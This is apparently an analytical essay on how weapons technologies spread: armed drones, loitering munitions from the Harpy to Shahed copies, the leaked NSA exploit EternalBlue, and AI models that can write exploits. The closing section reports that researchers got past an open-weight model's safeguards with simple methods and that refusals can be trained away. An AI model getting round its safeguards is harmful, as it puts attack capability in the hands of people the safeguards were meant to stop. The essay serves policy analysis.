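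Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Fuhrmann returned to the question in *Who's Prone to Drone?* (2022). Only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. In those years, non-democracies were more likely than democracies to buy them. Horowitz and his colleagues attribute much of the change to China, which began exporting armed drones at about that time. This explanation is plausible, but cameras, satellite links and light missiles were also getting cheaper, and the effects are hard to separate with only 21 countries.

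American export limits shaped this market. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, members normally refuse to export drones that, like the Reaper, can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States sold armed Reapers to Britain but turned down several other countries, some of which found another supplier. Jordan bought Chinese drones after Washington refused its request. Turkey, which had also failed to get armed American drones, developed its own. China does not belong to the regime, and Turkey's TB2 is too small to fall under its strictest rules.

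In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia, which reportedly lost 60 anti-aircraft missile systems in two weeks and then struggled to protect its troops. Ukraine had bought TB2s in 2019. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2024 that Turkey had made about two thirds of the world's armed drone sales since 2018, China about a quarter, and the United States under a tenth.

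In 2016 the United States persuaded more than 40 countries to sign a short declaration on responsible exports, but the declaration was not binding and China did not join. The United States has since moved towards selling more drones. According to Drone Wars, the first Trump administration asked the other members of the missile regime in 2020 to move Predator-type drones to a less restricted category, and they refused. In 2025 the second Trump administration planned to classify large drones as aircraft instead of missiles, which would make it easier to sell them to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

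The export limits may have slowed the spread of armed drones in the first decade, when America and Israel were almost the only possible suppliers. After that, they mainly affected who made the sales. Countries that want something cheaper than a Reaper can now also buy one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact.

### Precision and the threshold for force

Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, calls drones "the most discriminating use of force that has ever been developed", as quoted in Bowden's *How the Predator Drone Changed the Character of War*. A crew can safely watch a target for hours, wait until bystanders have left and fire a small missile. Earlier methods were often much worse at sparing bystanders. In 1985 a car bomb in Beirut, planted by Lebanese agents whom the CIA had recruited, killed more than 80 people but not its target, a cleric. The American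 air raid on Libya in 1986 killed 37 civilians. Some evidence also suggests that drone strikes work. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in 2016 that strikes in Pakistan were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks in the areas they hit.

The record on civilian deaths is less favourable than Pildes suggests. Larry Lewis, an analyst with access to classified American data, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He thought better training would help. The Obama administration estimated that its first seven years of strikes outside the main war zones killed 64 to 116 civilians, while the Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated 380 to 801. The government had secret intelligence that the Bureau lacked, but it was judging its own strikes, and in signature strikes it often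 did not know whom it had killed.

An accurate missile can still kill the wrong people if the target has been misidentified, as happened in Kabul, where the missile hit the car that the crew had aimed at. Watching a target for longer reduces some errors, but hours of video can also harden a mistaken first impression, and using AI software to sort the video does not remove that risk.

Critics such as Drone Wars argue that drones lower the threshold for using force because the attacker loses so few lives. In survey experiments, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in 2015 that Americans were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by ground troops. However, surveys measure attitudes rather than government decisions to use force, and governments have also used cruise missiles and crewed aircraft where the risk to pilots was small.

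The Pakistan campaign is better evidence for the critics. It is hard to imagine any president sending pilots or commandos on 430 raids into a country that was officially an ally. Most of those strikes would probably not have happened without drones, so comparing them with heavier bombing is too favorable to drones. The defenders' comparison is right for strikes that a government would have carried out anyway, as in Afghanistan.

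A president can also reduce drone strikes. In 2013 Obama required near certainty that no civilian would die in strikes outside war zones, and attacks in Pakistan fell from more than 120 in 2010 to a handful in 2016. The last strike there that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism recorded was in 2018. But Obama's rule was only presidential policy, and his successor relaxed it in 2017. American drones carried out 238 strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan over the next two years. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, but by then it was flying the Reaper, which is larger and carries more missiles.

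## Loitering munitions, from radar hunters to mass-produced attack drones

Predator and Reaper drones fly slowly and are meant to return, so they are useful mainly over countries that cannot shoot them down. Engineers designed loitering munitions for defended airspace. Anti-aircraft missile batteries need radar to find aircraft and guide missiles towards them, and a pilot sent to destroy the radar has to fly within the missiles' range. Israel lost about a hundred aircraft in the 1973 war, many to Soviet-built missiles.

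Nine years later the Israeli air force did much better against Syrian batteries in Lebanon. It sent in decoy drones, Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them, and Israeli missiles homed in on the signals. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) traces Israel's first loitering munition, the Harpy, to that campaign. The batteries were a real danger to pilots, but Israel had already found a way to counter them when it built the Harpy, which makes the weapon a weaker example of a defensive emergency than the atomic bomb.

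### A target that gives off a signal

A missile that homes in on radar flies for only a few minutes, and the radar crew can often defeat it by switching the radar off. The Harpy, a drone that its maker unveiled in the early 1990s, can circle until the radar comes on again. Before launch, its crew sets where it may attack and which types of radar to look for. The drone flies to the area by satellite navigation or a programmed route, turns on its receiver and searches for matching signals. If it finds several targets, software can rank them by rules the crew loaded beforehand. The drone then dives into the radar without anyone approving the attack, so it is a fully autonomous weapon.

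Boulanin and Verbruggen knew in 2017 of only four loitering munitions in service that could do this, all of them Israeli. They thought most governments and campaigners would find nearly all the autonomous weapons then in use unproblematic. The Harpy's target explains much of this tolerance. An air-defence radar must transmit to work, and its pulses differ from those of ordinary civilian equipment, so the software can recognise it without interpreting an image. Few civilians stand near one, and the alternative was to risk a pilot. These are good reasons, but they depend on the crew choosing the area well, because the Harpy's receiver cannot detect a school next to the radar.

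Germany, Britain and the United States also developed loitering munitions that would have attacked without human approval, and cancelled all of them. Cost and technical problems played a part, but Boulanin and Verbruggen name the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The American LOCAAS would have used a laser scanner to recognise vehicles by their shape. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times, and the project ended in 2007 after seventeen years. No treaty required these cancellations, which left the market for radar hunters to Israel.

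### The Harpys in China

Israel sold China about a hundred Harpys in the 1990s for $55 million to $70 million, according to the political scientist Yitzhak Shichor's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China*, published by the Jamestown Foundation. That is roughly $550,000 to $700,000 each, presumably including launchers and support. Israel told Washington about the deal, and the Americans were unhappy but did not explicitly object. The Harpy contained no American technology that would have given them a formal say.

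The sale became public in July 2002, when the Washington Times reported that Harpys had appeared in a Chinese exercise opposite Taiwan. In 2003 Israel agreed to a Chinese request to renew the drones' spare parts, and it again informed Washington. Harpy components probably reached Israel in August 2004. By December American officials had concluded that the Israelis were upgrading the drones as well as servicing them. They feared new sensors that could find a radar even after its crew had switched it off, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*. Switching off was the simplest defence Taiwanese and American crews had.

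Israel considered the work on China's Harpy drones part of the original contract. Washington wanted Israel to stop the work and confiscate the Chinese-owned parts, and it suspended Israel's role in developing the F-35 fighter. By late May 2005 the two governments had reached a compromise, which Globes' *Harpy UAV compromise with US* (2005) summarised as no upgrades for China. Israel expected to pay China compensation. In August the two governments announced that they would consult each other on future Israeli arms sales. A Pentagon spokesman said that this gave the United States no veto, according to the United Nations' *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales*.

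American pressure stopped the upgrade but could not remove the drones China already had. Shichor predicted in 2005 that China would eventually build its own. In 2017 a Chinese exhibitor showed a mock-up of the ASN-301 at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, and Rojkes Dombe found it almost indistinguishable from the Harpy (*China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*, 2017). Taiwan displayed its own lookalike two years later. Israel Defense's *Once again, Taiwan Presents Harpy-Like 'Suicide' Drone* (2019) describes a promotional video in which the drone's intended targets are Chinese aircraft carriers.

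The United States seriously objected about ten years too late. In the mid-1990s it could have asked Israel to give up a fairly small order, but it had less reason then to worry about the Chinese navy and air force. This is a commercial example of the Collingridge dilemma.

### Putting a person at the controls

The Harpy's successor, the Harop, adds a camera and a human operator, as Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* describes. It can still attack radars on its own, but the camera also lets the operator attack anything visible and call the drone off until a few seconds before impact.

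Azerbaijan used the Harop in April 2016 against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region the two countries had fought over since the last years of the Soviet Union. Boulanin and Verbruggen list six targets, including air-defence systems, artillery, a military runway and a bus full of volunteers. The Azerbaijanis reportedly kept an operator in control throughout. A bus emits no signal that identifies it as military, so someone had to judge who was on board.

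Azerbaijan used Israeli loitering munitions, including Harops, in its 2020 war with Armenia, and destroyed air defences that included the long-range Russian S-300, according to FPRI's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* (2026). This was close to the Harpy's original purpose, except that Azerbaijan was clearing the way for an offensive.

American patrols in Afghanistan that came under fire from hidden positions often had to wait for aircraft or artillery. The Switchblade, which the US Army first ordered in 2011, fits in a backpack and flies for about ten minutes. A soldier launches it from a tube, watches its video and steers it into the target or calls off the attack. Other manufacturers followed, and the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017) describes many loitering munitions as a way to give infantry their own guided weapon.

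The Switchblade was as defensive in purpose as the Harpy, since it protected small groups of soldiers in immediate danger, but its usual target was a person. In 2022 the United States sent more than 700 Switchblades to Ukraine for use against the Russian army.

### Iran's Shahed-136 and Russia's Geran-2

In September 2019 a swarm of drones badly damaged two Saudi oil installations, Abqaiq and Khurais. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement that Iran arms, claimed the attack. Saudi officials displayed the wreckage of a triangular drone with a small engine and a wooden propeller. Outside experts had not seen this model, the Iranian Shahed-131, before. Its larger successor, the Shahed-136, appeared publicly in December 2021 in an Iranian exercise that included an attack on a mock-up of Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona.

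Analysts often call the Shahed-136 a loitering munition, but in RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs* the Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin describes it as a cruise missile with a propeller, because it normally flies straight to a location its crew programs before launch. People choose the target, so the basic model is not an autonomous weapon either. It flies at about 180 kilometres an hour and carries 20 to 50 kilograms of explosive. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* estimates that it costs $20,000 to $50,000, at most a tenth of what China paid for a Harpy. An American Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million.

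Ukrainians found the first Shahed fragments in September 2022. Russia had repainted the drones and renamed the larger model Geran-2. Iran first denied supplying them, then admitted that it had sold some before the invasion. By 2023 the two countries were setting up production at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Russia. Once the drones were being made there, Iran could no longer have ended the attacks simply by stopping deliveries.

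Ukraine's armed forces counted about 400 launches by the end of November 2022, or five a day. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones and the rest decoys, according to Anokhin (2026) in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. A newsletter, Owl Insight (2026), reports in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* that the total was 6,421 in November 2026, more than 200 a day, and that Ukraine brought down 82% of the drones. That left about 1,100, or dozens a day, though not all of them hit something.

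Many of the newest drones have jet engines, which make them faster and harder to intercept. Russia launched about 530 of these in August 2026 and more than 2,730 in September, of which Ukraine intercepted about 55%, according to *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November* (Myronyshena, 2026). The forecast that Russia could launch 6,500 came from Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, and was probably too high. Owl Insight's figures imply about 2,800 in November, although they cover only night-time attacks.

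Russia aims many of these drones at Ukraine's electricity supply. Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 16 January 2026* (2026) reports that President Zelensky declared a nationwide energy emergency on 14 January 2026, after a winter campaign against power plants and the grid. On 16 November strikes cut power in parts of six regions. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* interprets the wider missile and drone campaign as an attempt to wear down Ukraine's ability to fight, repair, govern and negotiate, partly through pressure on civilians.

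### The American copy

The United States has since copied the Shahed. An American official told TWZ that the U.S. military had obtained an Iranian Shahed, which was then reverse-engineered (*U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*, 2026). The Arizona company SpektreWorks makes the resulting drone, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS. It costs about $35,000, so the price of one Tomahawk would buy 57. On 3 December 2025, Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones, according to Airforce Technology.

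American forces first used LUCAS in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Iranian Shaheds hit the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain the same day. Officials would not disclose how many LUCAS drones the military had launched or what the drones had struck, so outsiders cannot judge how well they worked.

Iran launched more than 2,000 Shaheds in the first six days of the war, according to BISI's *The Shahed model* (2026). Its drones and missiles hit a Kuwaiti refinery, desalination plants in the United Arab Emirates and Dubai's international airport. Within weeks, an Emirati one-way attack drone was also being used against Iran. Ball's *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* (2026) dates the first documented case to 20 March.

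The American programme kept growing after its first use in combat. In November 2026 Machina Labs, a Californian robotics company, won a $9 million contract to prove that its robots could build LUCAS drones in shipping containers near the front, according to *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories* (Altman, 2026). *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company is also developing a metal airframe for a new drone of the same class.

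### Which designs came from which

The evidence for a single line of descent from the Harpy to LUCAS is uneven. TWZ draws that line and extends it back to a German project. In the 1980s the German company Dornier developed a triangular drone to attack Soviet radars, in a programme with the United States. The project ended in 1994 and the drone never entered service, according to *Bollocks to the Iranian Engineers*, a blog post by CDR Salamander that credits Germany and America with the Shahed.

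| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dornier's drone to the Harpy | Inferred | Similar shape and purpose, same period |
| Harpy to China's ASN-301 | Sale documented, copying inferred | China owned the Harpy, and the two look almost identical |
| Harpy to Taiwan's drone | Inferred | Resemblance; the Harpy's maker denies involvement |
| Harpy to Shahed-131 | Inferred | Resemblance and the judgement of some analysts |
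| Shahed-131 to Shahed-136 | Documented | Wreckage and published dimensions |
| Shahed-136 to Russia's Geran-2 | Documented | Iranian deliveries, wreckage and the factory at Alabuga |
| Shahed-136 to LUCAS | Documented | American officials' own account |

The most important poorly documented link is between the Harpy and the Shahed-131. CSIS states without qualification that Iran copied the Harpy and added satellite navigation, relying on IISS (2026), a survey of military drones by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Rubin calls the Shahed's origins "quite obscure" and suggests that a possible ancestor is the Touphan, a triangular drone with a camera that an Iranian news agency pictured in 2014. The Touphan may itself have imitated the Harpy, but nobody has published evidence that would settle the question, such as drawings, evidence of a captured Harpy or an engineer's testimony.

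Even if Iran copied the shape, it may not have needed to. Rubin writes that any handyman could make the Shahed's carbon-fibre and honeycomb airframe. Its engines are Iranian copies of British and German designs that model-makers also use, and much of its navigation equipment is on open sale. In 2022, American officials were investigating how 82% of the parts in the Shaheds that fell in Ukraine had come from the United States. The idea is also older than the Harpy, since Germany launched thousands of pilotless V-1 flying bombs at London in 1944. Iran could not buy modern combat aircraft, so it had good reason to develop something similar on its own.

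This reply is convincing for the Shahed, because Iran would probably have built a cheap long-range attack drone without the Harpy, perhaps with different wings. It is less convincing for China, which had a hundred Harpys to study. For LUCAS, the Shahed's example mattered more than its engineering. American companies could have built such a drone decades earlier, but the US military preferred small numbers of expensive missiles until Russia and Iran showed what large numbers of cheap drones could do.

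Cheap attack drones would probably be harder to withdraw than the Harpy, because their makers can buy engines and satellite receivers from many sellers who also supply farmers, surveyors and hobbyists. In 2005 Washington could put pressure on the one company that supplied Harpys.

### From radars to trucks, people and power stations

The case for letting the Harpy attack without approval depended on the radar's signal. A truck emits no such signal, so software would have to recognise it in an image. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that such recognition deteriorated quickly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Human operators could identify targets for the Harop and the Switchblade, but they need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Jamming therefore gave armies a new reason to want autonomy, unrelated to protecting pilots from radars, and Ukrainian and Russian engineers have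 since acted on it.

A power station poses no such problem because it does not move, so a Shahed needs only its coordinates. The attacks in this history that have harmed civilians most therefore required neither autonomy nor an operator, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented them.

That may be changing as Russia starts using the Geran-2 against moving targets. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russian forces attacking Ukrainian supply lines with the Geran-2, glide bombs, small drones and "human safari" tactics, in which drone operators hunt individual people. The January 2026 issue of Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* reports that some Russian crews have controlled Shahed-type drones through Starlink terminals, and that Russia has fitted Geran-2s with shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to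 attack the Ukrainian aircraft that come to shoot them down.

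## Stolen cyber tools and AI models that can hack

To copy the Harpy or the Shahed, engineers needed an example or good pictures, and then a factory. Anyone can copy a cyber tool in seconds, and the copy works as well as the original. Many such tools rely on an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to access or control a computer. Unlike the theft of a missile, copying an exploit leaves the owner's version in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can then share it with everyone on the internet.

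Once a software maker repairs a flaw with an update, called a patch, an exploit for that flaw stops working on every computer that has installed the patch, no matter who holds the code. A government that owns an exploit can therefore disable other people's copies along with its own by telling the maker about the flaw, an option the CIA did not have for its missing Stinger missiles.

Governments had an early warning that such code can escape its target. Stuxnet, which American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have written out of fear of an Iranian bomb, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2010 security companies found it on computers in many other countries. It did little harm there because it was designed to act only on equipment like the plant's.

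### EternalBlue in secret use

EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, had no such restriction. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from foreign communications and computers, used it for more than five years. Most of what the public knows about those years comes from a May 2017 Washington Post report, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. The report relies on anonymous former employees. One called the intelligence EternalBlue produced "unreal", and another compared using it to fishing with dynamite.

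The NSA developed EternalBlue for its constant search for terrorist plots and secret nuclear programmes rather than for a single emergency, so there was no end date that might have prompted a review.

At first, EternalBlue often crashed the computers it attacked, so the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. American government computers ran the same software, and one former employee said that if a target discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable. The agency made the tool more reliable and kept using it.

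Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director when the report appeared, said that disclosing every flaw the agency found would be "unilateral disarmament". Unilateral disarmament, where a state gives up a weapon that its rival keeps, is the worst outcome in Jervis's table. The phrase is fair for the NSA's tools as a whole, since other governments would keep theirs. It is misleading for a single flaw, because a patch would have stopped Russian or Chinese hackers from using the EternalBlue flaw if they had also found it.

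### The theft and the two attacks of 2017

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published its first set of NSA tools. The Obama administration decided to warn the companies whose products were affected, since the leak had already reduced the tools' intelligence value. Nobody has publicly established how the group got the tools. The FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, who had taken home a huge amount of secret material, but it has not shown that he was the source.

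The NSA learned that EternalBlue had also been stolen and warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. According to the Post, this was worse than publishing the flaw alone, because turning a flaw into a working tool takes time and talent, and with the exploit public even a novice could do damage.

WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin, began spreading on 12 May. *Ethical Implications of WannaCry*, by Osamor, Odum and colleagues, estimates that it had infected about 1,000 computers after four hours, 50,000 after twelve and 200,000 within a day. Between the fourth and twelfth hours, the number doubled roughly every 85 minutes. British hospitals cancelled procedures, and the program also reached Russia's interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. The Next Web's *NSA knew about the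 vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) gives a total of more than 230,000 computers, while Baram's *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons* (2018) gives more than 300,000 in 150 countries. Lloyd's of London and Cyence, a company that models cyber risk, estimated that losses exceeded $4 billion, according to Osamor and colleagues.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted at least 2,000 affected organisations in the first day, including banks, the Kyiv metro and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. Baram puts the damage in the millions of dollars, which is far too low. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, later told Wired that the damage came to more than $10 billion.

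Baram attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. The NSA's tool was meant for quietly collecting intelligence, but WannaCry used it for extortion and NotPetya used it for sabotage. In February 2018 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group based in Iran was also using the tool.

### Why the patch did not end the harm

The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did. WGBH's *Microsoft president urges nuclear-like limits on cyberweapons* (2017) reports that many companies had not installed it, and that some victims were running Windows XP, a 16-year-old system that Microsoft no longer normally patched. Negligence was part of the reason, but a hospital may also depend on equipment that works only with old software, and a large company has to check that an update will not break something else. Microsoft acknowledged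 that updating can be a "formidable practical challenge".

NotPetya could spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network, according to The Next Web. An office that had updated 499 of its 500 computers could therefore still lose all of them.

The government might also have warned people more loudly. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* notes that the agency told Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought the disclosure had worked and that the failure came afterwards, when no senior official announced that the patch was unusually urgent. Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reports that a Department of Homeland Security official told Reuters the department had run an "aggressive awareness campaign" for industry from March. A louder warning would have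 helped defenders, but it would also have shown criminals which flaw to study.

WannaCry mostly spared American computers. While the tools were in secret use, the American military and many other institutions had updated their most vulnerable software. Critics quoted in the Post ask what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in 2014, before those updates, or if Microsoft had not had a patch ready.

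### Stockpiling or poor security

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, blamed governments that stockpile software flaws. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after WannaCry began, he compared the theft from the NSA to stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. He wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. Microsoft had an interest in blaming the NSA, since its programmers had written the faulty code.

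*Don't Blame NSA for WannaCry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017), written by a former White House cybersecurity official, accepts the comparison between the stolen exploit and a stolen Tomahawk missile, but argues that the United States would respond to a missile theft by guarding its missiles better, not scrapping them. It blames the NSA for losing the exploit but not for building it, because spying is the agency's job and the intelligence had probably saved lives, though the writer admits to not knowing what intelligence the NSA had collected with it. The essay also argues that earlier disclosure would have changed little, since no warning could have got hospitals to stop using Windows XP.

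The argument about Windows XP is weak, because Kaspersky found soon after the attack that nearly all the infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. Their owners had two months to install it. They would have had five years if the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, and most would have received the patch by updating or replacing their machines as usual.

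The essay is more convincing when it argues that a spy agency needs some secret exploits. But exploits are harder to guard than missiles, because a single successful copy is enough to lose control of them for good. American agencies had already lost large quantities of secrets to Chelsea Manning in 2010 and Edward Snowden in 2013, and CIA hacking tools had appeared on WikiLeaks. Given that record, the NSA should have treated theft as a likely result of keeping an exploit for years.

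Other people can find the same flaw independently. *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks*, by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, describes two studies of how often this happens. Schneier and two Harvard colleagues examined more than 4,300 flaws and concluded that 15 to 20% are rediscovered within a year. Researchers at the Rand Corporation, using less data, put the figure below 6%. If those rates stayed constant for five years, the chance of somebody else finding a given flaw would be 56 to 67% on the Harvard figures and at most 27% on Rand's. NSA staff reply that their flaws are harder to find than the ones in such studies. Schneier answers that the tools the Shadow Brokers published did not look consistently different.

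Schneier would let the NSA keep each software flaw secret for six months, or up to a year in exceptional cases, and then require it to tell the software's maker. This is a sunset clause for individual weapons. It would have forced the NSA to give up EternalBlue by about 2013, though the agency would have to keep finding new flaws. The proposal also answers much of the Council on Foreign Relations essay, since the agency could go on spying and thieves would have less time to steal each exploit.

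### How the United States decides which flaws to disclose

American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret for intelligence use. The process dates from 2010, and in 2014 the Obama administration relaunched it as a review among agencies including the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published the main criteria that year. Officials ask how widely the country's infrastructure uses the software, how much risk the flaw poses if it stays open, how badly they need the intelligence, and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw.

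Michael Rogers, then the NSA's director, said that the government discloses 91% of the flaws it finds, and his predecessor, Keith Alexander, put it at about 90%. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* questions the figure, and outsiders cannot check it. Even if it is right, it gives trivial and dangerous flaws equal weight. A government that found 1,000 flaws and disclosed 910 would keep 90, which could well be the most useful ones. The NSA kept the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

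Schneier could not tell whether every flaw went through the process, or whether officials ever reconsidered the ones they had kept. The NSA appears to have begun using EternalBlue after 2010, so either officials approved keeping it through the process or nobody submitted it. After WannaCry, a source told Reuters that the review meetings were less frequent under Trump than under Obama. Senators Ron Johnson and Brian Schatz proposed writing the process into law, but Congress did not pass such a law. The White House published the rules in November 2017. In 2025 the journalist Kim Zetter reported the first official count, which was 39 flaws disclosed in 2023. The government did not say how many it had kept.

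### AI models that write exploits

A patch disables one exploit, but an AI model that can write exploits can look for another flaw. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to secure their own software.

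Anthropic argued for urgency because it expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and it wanted defenders to have them first. Frisch and Peierls reasoned similarly in 1940, from what a rival might soon be able to do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

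The April release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified, according to Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic wrote in its update that day, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that people could no longer verify, report and patch flaws as fast as the model found them. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

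A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction had lasted nine weeks. Sceptics thought the company had exaggerated the danger, noting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had a normal launch. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. GPT-5.5 came out the same month as Mythos Preview, so the same problem would probably have arisen within weeks even if Anthropic had never built its model.

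### The lag between closed and open models

Users can reach Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could cut off access to it. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it. Users can also train away its refusals, and no company can see what they do with it. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match the best closed ones to prepare for attackers who can use the same abilities without restriction. In 2026, several groups measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

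| Tester and month | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) and 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | The leading closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 4 to 5 months |

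*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models on 70 separate tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the frontier on the tasks and nearly seven on the networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

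*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) is based on Epoch AI's cyber index. Its estimate is longer than AISI's, but the two groups ran different tests on different models, so the difference does not show that the lag had grown.

Some open-weight models are further behind. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit in one test, where the strongest models succeeded in about 20 on average. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out within months. Moonshot said it had cut the hacking data before releasing the new model's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). However, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched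 Anthropic's June model on three new and better-defended simulated networks. The cut may have weakened the model, but not enough to keep it below the level that had worried Anthropic in the spring.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. It then published them. In September, Anthropic's researchers tested the published model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits and got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to call open models dangerous, but CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

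### What a few months give defenders

The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out in August. The organisations that joined in June had it for less than three months before the release. Small companies and hospitals outside the programme had only the patches that others produced.

Much of that time passes before any user is safer. If the lag is six months, a software company might need two months to get access and scan its code, one month to check what the model has reported, and two more to write, test and release the repairs. Its customers would then have one month to install them. In 2017, hundreds of thousands of Windows computers still lacked a repair two months after its release.

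Repairs can also help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work out a flaw in Firefox from a published fix before users had received the update. Ten thousand published fixes can therefore help anyone with a capable model attack systems that have not yet been updated. Epoch AI's researchers recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Firefox and Google's Chrome already issue weekly updates, but hospital equipment and factory controls are not updated weekly and may be the most exposed.

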